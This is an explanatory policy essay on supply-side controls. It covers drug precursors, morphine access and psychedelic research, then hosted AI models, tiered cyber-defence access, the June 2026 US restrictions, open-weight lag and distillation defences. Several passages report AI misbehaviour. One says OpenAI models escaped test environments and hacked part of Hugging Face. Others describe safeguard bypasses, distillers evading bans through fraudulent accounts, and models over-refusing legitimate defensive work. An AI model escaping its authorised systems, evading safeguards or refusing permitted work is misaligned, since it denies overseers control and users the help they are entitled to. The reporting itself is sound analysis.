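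One of these crackdowns was unusually large. In mid-1995 DEA shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half the ingredients for methamphetamine made in the United States. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next:

| Measure | Change after the 1995 disruption | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | From 90 percent to 20 percent | Near its old level within 18 months |
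| Hospital admissions involving amphetamines | Down 50 percent | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions involving amphetamines | Down 35 percent | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50 percent | Near the old level within 18 months |

Use of the drug among people arrested for any offence also fell by 55 percent, but neither violent nor property crime fell substantially. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes the researchers, who attributed the initial success to a highly concentrated supply of ingredients and doubted that the method would work as well for cocaine or heroin.

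Controls on methaqualone lasted, while those on ephedrine did not, mainly because medicine hardly needed methaqualone and governments could close down the whole trade. Ephedrine was needed for cold remedies, so it had to stay on sale. Once it left the factory, governments had to separate honest buyers from traffickers among thousands of wholesalers and shops. The number of manufacturers cannot explain the difference, because both drugs came from a handful of factories.

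Methamphetamine makers could also switch recipes. They moved to ephedrine around 1980, when the government restricted a different ingredient, phenyl-2-propanone. After Mexico banned most pseudoephedrine products in 2008, its traffickers returned to phenyl-2-propanone and learned to make it from chemicals that were easier to buy.

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective*, estimate that state shop-counter rules for cold medicine cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent. This matters to people living nearby because the chemicals are toxic and often catch fire. When some places went further and required a prescription, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found fewer small laboratories but no effect on the price of methamphetamine, and concluded that production could move elsewhere.

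American border officers seized 67,000 kg of methamphetamine in 2021, the most in at least a decade. UNODC (2025), the United Nations drug office, reported record methamphetamine seizures of 236 tons in East and Southeast Asia in 2024, up 24 percent from 2023.

Haislip thought the method was right and blamed his loss on the exemptions and a staff shortage. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* draws on reporting by the *Oregonian* and takes a similar view. The 1995 figures give this view some support, since halving hospital admissions for even part of a year prevents a lot of suffering. But Congress took years to make each repair to the law, and traffickers adjusted in months.

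Critics see the quick recovery as the normal result. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* describes successful reductions in drug supply as isolated and temporary. In the Czech Republic, where people mostly made methamphetamine in small batches, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that restricting the ingredients did not reduce poisonings and may have helped organised crime take over.

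A stronger criticism is the "prohibition ratchet" described in *Organised crime and the efforts to combat it* (2010), in which dealers dilute a drug during a shortage and keep diluting it afterwards, so that each crackdown permanently lowers purity and raises dealers' profits. The American methamphetamine figures do not fit this account, because purity recovered almost completely.

### Too little morphine

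American regulators were allowing too many opioids while most of the world had too few. The *Lancet* Commission on Palliative Care and Pain Relief, an international group of health experts, reported in 2017 that about 61 million people a year experienced serious suffering from illness that palliative care could relieve. More than 80 percent of them lived in low- and middle-income countries. From 2010 to 2013, the world distributed 298.5 tonnes of opioids a year, measured in morphine equivalent, and low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes. In 2013 the American quota for oxycodone alone was more than 1,000 times that amount.

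Fear and paperwork are usually larger obstacles than cost, which explains little of the gap. Morphine is off patent, and the Commission estimated that closing the gap would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices available, though poor countries often pay more than rich ones because they order small amounts. In some countries only a few specialists can prescribe morphine, and many pharmacies do not stock it because a pharmacist who makes a mistake in the records risks prison.

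India shows how a law against trafficking can affect patients. It grows opium poppies legally and exports opium for medicine. In 1985 it passed a strict narcotics law under which a hospital might need several licences from different offices to buy morphine. Medical use fell by about 97 percent over the next 12 years. Parliament simplified the rules in 2014, but the Commission still estimated that India was meeting only 4 percent of its need. Uganda, with far less money per person, reached 11 percent. It lets specially trained nurses prescribe morphine and makes a cheap liquid form of it.

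Newer figures suggest the gap remains. Members of the Commission estimated in 2025 that the number of people with serious health-related suffering had reached 73.5 million in 2021, mainly because populations are growing and ageing. The World Health Organization reported in 2023 that typical morphine use per person was 63 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones.

Reformers blame the treaty system for leading officials to worry about addiction and ignore pain. Nobody penalises governments for leaving patients without morphine. Defenders of the treaties note that the 1961 convention describes narcotic drugs as indispensable for relieving pain and calls on governments to ensure they are available. Canada and Germany use a great deal of morphine under the same convention, so it does allow generous medical access. The fault lies mostly in national laws, training and priorities,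 though the International Narcotics Control Board can be criticised for accepting implausibly low estimates for so long.

The American opioid epidemic has made health ministries more cautious. In response, the Commission recommended expanding access to plain, quick-acting morphine, mainly for palliative care, and keeping drug companies from marketing it. Much of the American increase came from expensive branded pills that salespeople promoted for back pain and similar conditions.

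### Psychedelic research stops and restarts

From the late 1940s the Swiss company Sandoz supplied LSD to psychiatrists, who tried it as a treatment for alcoholism, anxiety and depression. By the mid-1960s they had published more than 1,000 papers covering about 40,000 patients. Few of the studies would meet modern standards, because most lacked a proper comparison group.

A 1962 law required drug companies to prove that their products worked and gave the FDA more power over trials, which ended the informal distribution of LSD to interested doctors. Congress outlawed its unauthorised manufacture and sale in 1965, and Sandoz stopped supplying it around the same time. In 1970, Congress put LSD and psilocybin, the active compound in "magic" mushrooms, in Schedule I. The last large American programme of psychedelic therapy, in Maryland, closed in the mid-1970s.

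Scientists resumed such work with human volunteers only in 1990, when psychiatrist Rick Strassman began a study of DMT, a short-acting psychedelic. A Johns Hopkins University team published an influential psilocybin study in 2006. The FDA later agreed to speed up its review of MDMA for post-traumatic stress and psilocybin for depression, but in 2024 it declined to approve MDMA and asked for another trial. One difficulty was that most participants could tell whether they had received the drug, which could have affected how they rated their own symptoms. In June 2025 the company Compass Pathways reported that a single 25 mg dose of psilocybin lowered scores on a 60-point depression scale by a modest 3.6 points more than a placebo did.

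In 2013 Nutt, the British psychiatrist who ranked drugs by harm, and two colleagues argued that scheduling had held back neuroscience and new treatments for decades. A drug stays in Schedule I until doctors have good evidence that it works, but the Schedule I rules make that evidence more expensive to collect. Scientists need a special registration, secure storage and approval for each study, and universities and funders may avoid the research as a result.

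Defenders reply that the law has always allowed approved research, and that the revival happened with the drugs still in Schedule I. The dates partly support them, because LSD research was already shrinking before 1970 under the new rules on trials. Drug companies also had little reason to pay for trials of old compounds they could not easily patent. But neither reason fully explains a gap of about 15 years, since private donors eventually paid for much of the revival and could have done so earlier if the drugs had been less stigmatised and easier to study.

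The production quotas show how much the position has changed. In 2019 DEA allowed American manufacturers to make 30 grams of psilocybin. The 2026 quota is 50,000 grams, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Caps Ephedrine Quotas* (2026), enough for two million doses of 25 mg. No trial needs that many, but companies also use psilocybin to develop and test a product, and they need stock ready if the FDA approves it.

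## AI models behind an interface: use without possession

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers keeps control of it because customers never receive the model, whereas a pharmacist has no control over a tablet once the patient takes it home. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus software that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. A customer's request travels over the internet to a data centre, where the company's computers run the model and send back an answer. Developers can connect their own programs to the model in the same way, through an application programming interface (API).

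A customer can use the model through the interface but can't copy it or delete its safeguards. A rival can train an imitation on the model's answers, a practice called distillation, but still doesn't have the original.

### How a company controls each request

An account links requests to a customer, and the company can close it. For ordinary use, the company may ask only for an email address and a payment card, but for riskier work it verifies the customer's identity.

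Customers also agree to usage rules. OpenAI forbids them to use its models to compromise computer systems. The ban extends to ordinary security techniques if the customer has malicious intent or does more than the system's owner has allowed.

Staff could not read every request, so software looks for signs of misuse. Developers train the model to refuse some dangerous requests, and they run separate filters that block requests or answers. The company can suspend the account of anyone who keeps breaking the rules, or withdraw the model from everyone if it turns out to be too dangerous.

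These controls are much faster than those on drugs or uranium, because a filter can act before the answer reaches the customer. But the company has to see what its customers are doing, which many of them dislike. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that this policy has real drawbacks with customers.

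An interface lets customers use a model without possessing it, but they keep the answers it gives them. If a model writes a program that breaks into a certain kind of server, the customer still has that program after the company closes the account.

### From GPT-2's download to GPT-3's waiting list

OpenAI first tried releasing a model gradually. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. It worried that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it let the public download only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

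The staged release delayed the full model by almost nine months, though OpenAI could not take back any version once it was out. During that time OpenAI watched for misuse and found no strong evidence of it, while outside researchers studied how convincing the model's text was and how to detect it. Many AI researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger, and complained that they could not check its results without the model. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model, which they said took about $50,000 worth of computing time.

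OpenAI never offered the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 for download, but sold access to it through an API from June 2020. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few organisations could run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse more easily. Only the last reason was about safety. In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to the underlying model, while everyone else could only send requests through the API.

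At first OpenAI granted access case by case. Developers joined a waiting list and described what they wanted to build, then needed a second approval before they could offer the product to the public. In 2021 OpenAI wanted Jason Rohrer, a game designer, to monitor conversations on his website, Project December, and restrict what users could do. The site let people create chatbots, and one man had used it to imitate his dead fiancée. Rohrer refused, partly because he considered the chats private, and OpenAI ended his access.

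OpenAI then relaxed its checks. In November 2021 it ended the waiting list for developers in the countries it served. A year later it launched ChatGPT, which people could use with a free account. In March 2023 it stopped reviewing developers' products before launch, and said that better automated monitoring had made this possible. Staff could hardly have approved each of millions of users in advance, and delaying customers would have lost the company income. In April 2025 OpenAI brought back some identity checks and began asking organisations for government identification before they could use certain advanced models through the API.

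### Tiered access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not offer it to the public. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including makers of widely used software. It aimed to give them lead time to repair their software.

Google and OpenAI run similar programmes. Google's, called Fairwind, lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on security work (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). These companies need separate tiers because defenders and attackers ask for the same things. A researcher who tests a server's defences may have to break into it, and a model receives the same request whether the server belongs to the researcher's employer or to a stranger. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders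 a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders found that the leading models often refused to help them.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, called Blue and Red:

| Level | Who can get it | What changes | Advanced requests completed, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Usual safeguards | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work, on some models | 2.0% |
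| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals cannot apply | Specialised security models | 95.0% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | Newest security model | Not yet released |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models responded to advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5 percent of the requests with ordinary customer access and 2.0 percent with Blue access. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95.0 percent. Its predecessor responded to 57.3 percent, and security researchers had complained about how often it refused.

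Blue access lifts the separate filters, but nearly all these refusals came from the model's own training, so it made almost no difference. OpenAI had to train GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. The test counts responses without checking whether they are correct. It also leaves out the routine work that Blue is for, such as reviewing code, so a score of 1.5 percent does not mean the standard model is useless to defenders. On another OpenAI test, which scored models on finding flaws and reporting them well, GPT-5.6-Cyber did slightly worse than Sol. Much of the benefit to Red customers therefore comes from fewer refusals, although the specialised model was also better at turning known flaws into working exploits.

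To join, an organisation fills in a form and has a verification company, Persona, check that the business is genuine. OpenAI then decides which tier the organisation qualifies for, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Access is off by default until an administrator turns it on for particular employees or projects. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must normally also come from approved internet addresses. Individuals who want Blue access must be at least 18, prove their identity, pay for a subscription and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that stops anyone from signing in with a stolen password alone.

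Many of these conditions are meant to prevent diversion. An approved account is worth stealing or renting out, so OpenAI requires strong sign-in methods and bars customers from reselling access or building it into a product for others. A Daybreak customer may not pass its access to anyone outside its organization, whereas a select-agent laboratory may send a vial to another registered laboratory.

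OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of Red customers on 5 November 2026 and said the rest would get it over the following weeks. Shao reports that researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of which were new. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026), OpenAI reported all the flaws, and developers have fixed them. These fixes are good evidence that defenders can use a head start.

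Vetting customers does not help if the model goes beyond its instructions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from internal test environments and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a major online repository of AI software. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of this incident, to make it better at staying within the systems a customer has authorised it to use. OpenAI also added monitoring to detect when the model breaks rules.

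### The June 2026 restrictions

Until June 2026, AI companies largely decided for themselves who could use their models. President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but postponed it over concerns that it could make American companies less competitive. He signed a softer version on 2 June. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that this version cut the government's review period from a proposed 90 days to 30. The order encouraged but did not require developers to give the government early access to their models, and it explicitly said it was not intended to create mandatory licensing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

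Anthropic then released two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It presented Fable as a safer version of Mythos for general use. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

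Anthropic shut down both models for all customers. An ordinary account does not record its owner's citizenship, so the company had no quick way to exclude only foreigners. The next day a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

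Anthropic said the letter did not explain the national-security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. It admitted that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such bypasses. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new frontier models.

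On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the company's next release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) describes this as one of a series of negotiations between AI executives and officials. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved, and said this kind of approval process should not become the long-term default. Hours later Anthropic announced that a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5 again, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

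The more powerful Anthropic model was therefore back in limited use for a few days while the safer one was unavailable. This was defensible because a small group of known organisations is easier to supervise than hundreds of millions of customers. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached the wider public in July.

### Pressure toward monopoly

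For those few weeks, access was close to the monopoly end of the range. Sol had about 20 customers, less than a tenth of the number of institutions registered for select agents. Fable, which Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, had no customers.

The companies had strong reasons to want wider access. They earn money from each customer they admit, whereas a laboratory gains nothing when another laboratory registers to possess the plague bacterium. Shao cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and OpenAI argues that the most advanced defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in a few hands. OpenAI sells those capabilities and would make this argument in any case, but its commercial interest pushes against monopoly.

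Even so, developers tend to release their most capable models to a small group first, as with Mythos in April, Sol in June and GPT-6 Cyber in November. Access widens later, but by then a stronger model may have surpassed them. In August OpenAI delayed its general model Astra after safety tests showed that it had reached critical hacking abilities. Astra has since come out, but Blue customers get both it and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only with the standard safeguards. A hospital's security team with Blue approval therefore has to use an older or smaller model if it wants fewer refusals. OpenAI has begun testing wider defensive access to Astra, so the restriction may be temporary.

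### Rules that rest on discretion

The June shutdown demonstrated the main advantage of keeping a model on a server, which is that access can be withdrawn quickly. After a single letter, every customer lost access to two models on the same day, faster than any government could recall exported reactors or OxyContin.

Officials had some reason to act before investigating. Anthropic itself had warned that attackers could misuse Mythos, and a company can restore a hosted model if the alarm proves false. If the danger was real, going 18 days without Fable was a small sacrifice to prevent a serious attack.

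The public evidence suggests that the danger was small. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. He found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also present. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, and the government's letter gave no details that outsiders could compare with Amazon's findings. But the Commerce Department accepts the same argument Stamos made under its own foreign-availability rules.

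The process was harder to defend. On 2 June the president had disclaimed any plan for mandatory licensing, but by 26 June his officials were approving individual customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model", without a law or oversight. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. The DEA's emergency scheduling of new drugs shows that a statutory process can be quick.

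There is a case for giving officials some discretion while models change every few weeks, since a detailed statute could be out of date before it took effect. But that discretion can let officials both impose and lift restrictions by letter. The June restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and lifting them did not settle when the government could impose them again.

### Should companies choose the users?

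For most models the company still decides who gets access, which many critics consider wrong for a technology of such public importance. A company could favour large customers or shut out a competitor and call it a safety decision. For access to Daybreak, OpenAI says it considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion leaves a great deal to judgement. The law lists the grounds on which the FBI can bar people from handling select agents, and those people can appeal, but no such list governs Daybreak.

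Shevlane replied to this objection that a neutral third party or a government could set some of the rules. This is sound in principle, because a company that hosts a model can enforce an outsider's rules as easily as its own. But four years after Shevlane's chapter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still run their own programmes, and when a government intervened, it was not as a neutral third party applying published rules.

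Researchers have complained for years about companies' control over access to AI models. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model used in about a hundred scientific papers, which would have made those experiments impossible to repeat. After protests, the company kept Codex available to researchers. A year later more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent safety researchers from losing their accounts, since testing a model's safeguards can break its usage rules.

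Similar complaints continue in security research. Independent researchers, however skilled, cannot apply for Red access. In autumn 2026 OpenAI told individual Blue users that it would use their data to improve its models even if they had opted out. Some users were angry because they feared they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. A company official told CyberScoop that users could still opt out of training and that the data would be used only to prevent misuse.

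Foreign users are in a weaker position because vetting cannot change their nationality. OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve China or Russia, and in 2025 Anthropic also barred companies elsewhere if owners from such countries held a majority. The June directive went further and covered citizens of America's closest allies. A bank in Singapore or Denmark must now consider whether its security should depend on a service that an American official can stop without warning. It might reasonably prefer a weaker model that it can download and keep, much as Britain responded to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 by building its own bomb.

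## How quickly downloadable AI models catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through an interface. This lag limits how long a company can control access to a capability, because refusing a customer matters much less once that customer can download a model that is just as good.

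### Measuring the lead time

The usual method compares the dates on which open and closed models reached the same test score:

lead time = date the open model's weights became public − date a closed model first reached the same score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this to major releases since May 2024. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale.

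The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first closed model to reach Kimi's score of 337, on 1 September, so the lead time was 64 days. Raschka also gives 93 days for the same model, counting to 3 December.

Both numbers are right. For 64 days, people could get that level of ability only from a company that controlled its use, and that number is fixed. On 3 December, someone using only downloadable models was 93 days behind the frontier, and that gap grows by one day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. If that took 90 days from Kimi's release, the gap would grow from 64 days to 154 and average 109. The average lag over time is therefore larger than the lag at release, even with the same models and scores.

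Moonshot had also offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own interface since 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 appeared. From then on, a customer whom Anthropic had turned away could try Moonshot, though Moonshot could still close the customer's account.

Other lead times in Raschka's comparison range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December. The first closed model to reach Ergo's score was Claude Fable 5, which the US government restricted in June. Less than six months later, anyone could download a model with a similar general score. The index does not show whether Ergo is as good at hacking as Fable 5, which was apparently the government's concern.

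### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have measured the gap in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a running series called *Open-weight models*, which includes separate estimates for general and hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete.

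| Source | What it compares | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, when the weights came out | About 2–6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |

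AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well on these as closed models from four months earlier. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. If the difference is real, attackers get help with single steps earlier than they get a model that can run a whole attack.

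AISI's comparison also does not cover the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open models will match them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's later estimate concerns a newer model, GLM-5.3, and may reflect some of the April jump.

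Mozilla's figure relies on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. This length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as open models can. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open AI, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's general estimate.

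The gap can also differ greatly between kinds of work, which a single number doesn't show. In Mozilla's comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of computer tasks, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating. On the usual scale, this means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time.

The gap between open and closed models seems to be narrowing over the long run. A 2024 Epoch AI report, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), put it at roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides language models into three eras and finds that open models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous era. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and matching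 the first model of an era is easier than matching the latest. Cloutier and colleagues also think the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading company makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did.

All these comparisons start from a closed model's release, but its developer had the capability earlier. If a company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April, and an open equivalent appears on 1 June, the measured gap is 61 days but the true lead time is 151. The early months are valuable if the company uses them to help defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Outsiders rarely know when a company finished training a model, so they usually cannot measure the true lead time.

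### How models become downloadable

The simplest way for a restricted model to become downloadable is through a leak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted them on the internet forum 4chan. Meta had vetted the applicants, but each one received a complete copy, so a single careless or disloyal recipient could leak the model. If 1,000 people have copies and each has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping theirs private, the chance that nobody leaks one is about 37 percent (0.999^1000). Offering the model through an interface avoids this problem because users never receive the weights, though an employee or a hacker could still steal them from the company.

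A rival can also train a similar model and publish it. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, kept a waiting list and blocked violent and sexual pictures. That August, Stability AI and its academic partners published Stable Diffusion, a roughly comparable model whose filter users could easily remove. People soon used it to make sexual images of real people. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through problems step by step but hid most of its reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model of similar ability, 130 days later and described how it had trained the model.

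Companies often have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. In July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. A company whose model is not the best may struggle to charge much for access, but can win users and influence by giving the model away. Nvidia, which sells chips, gains when more people run models on their own hardware. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American company that published its first open-weight model in October 2026.

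### Distillation

Rivals can catch up faster by training on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. It is an ordinary way for companies to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this to build R1. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing it too. Anthropic said they got around its ban on customers in China through resellers with networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

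Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. The data they most want is the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that in one Anthropic experiment, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on a programming test, compared with 71.8 percent for one trained on summaries.

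Anthropic therefore restricts customers' access to this reasoning and uses software to detect and block attempts to extract it. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It also lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying and charges for blocked requests. The software wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 requests, but that could still mean almost 10,000 mistakes in 10 million legitimate requests, and innocent customers would be charged for them. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

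OpenAI has reported a similar campaign against its models and has added defences. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the model's reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. Measures that help a company keep control of its model can therefore make it harder for customers to supervise it.

The fall in collected data does not show how much weaker the rivals' models will be. Even the model trained on summaries did fairly well in Anthropic's own test. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that seem effective at first can fail once a rival trains its model further. Distillers can also switch to a less protected company's models, so Anthropic wants other developers to adopt similar defences.

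Anthropic has a commercial reason to blame distillation for its rivals' progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats distillation's contribution as complex. Ending distillation would probably lengthen the lead time, but companies can also catch up by hiring good researchers, buying more computing power and reading published work.

### Removing hacking material before release

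Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accused, took an unusual precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

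| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. They also made Moonshot's model less useful to defenders, who use the same skills. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Someone who wanted the missing ability could download DeepSeek's model or train Kimi further on hacking material.

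Removing material from an open model's training data still makes more sense than teaching the model to refuse. Users who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily, whereas restoring missing knowledge takes data and skill. Some open models also refuse very little to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

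### The US government's exemption for open models

In August, three unnamed people familiar with the plan told Politico that the voluntary review under President Trump's June order would cover leading products from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says the exemption applies to open models made by US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

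The exemption is reasonable in that open models lag behind closed ones, so officials will usually have already reviewed a closed model with similar abilities. It also spares small developers a delay. But nobody can recall an open model, so it has to be safe enough on the first day. It would therefore make more sense to review the most capable open models first. The exemption could also encourage a company to publish a model's weights to avoid review, although this incentive is weak while the review is voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers is also voluntary, but it recommends safety measures for both open and closed models.

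The US government also considered banning Chinese open models but decided against it, according to Mozilla. By mid-October it had not put any of the models' developers on the Entity List over distillation, Zhou reports. That list restricts what American companies may export to a foreign organisation, so adding the developers would not have stopped Americans from downloading their models.

Some members of Congress want narrower limits. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese AI models, or software that relies on them. A Senate proposal would require similar rules for the Defense Department and cover models substantially derived from the Chinese ones, so that suppliers could not avoid the rules by renaming a model. Neither was law when Zhou wrote.

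A general ban would have been hard to enforce, because copies of the files are on private computers around the world. It would have done little to stop criminals or foreign attackers. Law-abiding American businesses and researchers would have lost access, including defenders who want to study the models attackers use. Restricting government purchases is easier to justify, since agencies can check their own software and have particular reasons to distrust a foreign supplier.

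### For and against publishing weights

The main argument for open models is that people can use them without anyone's permission. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it later. Scientists can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves using a phone without a signal.

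Open models can also be much cheaper, which helps small security teams as much as it helps criminals. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

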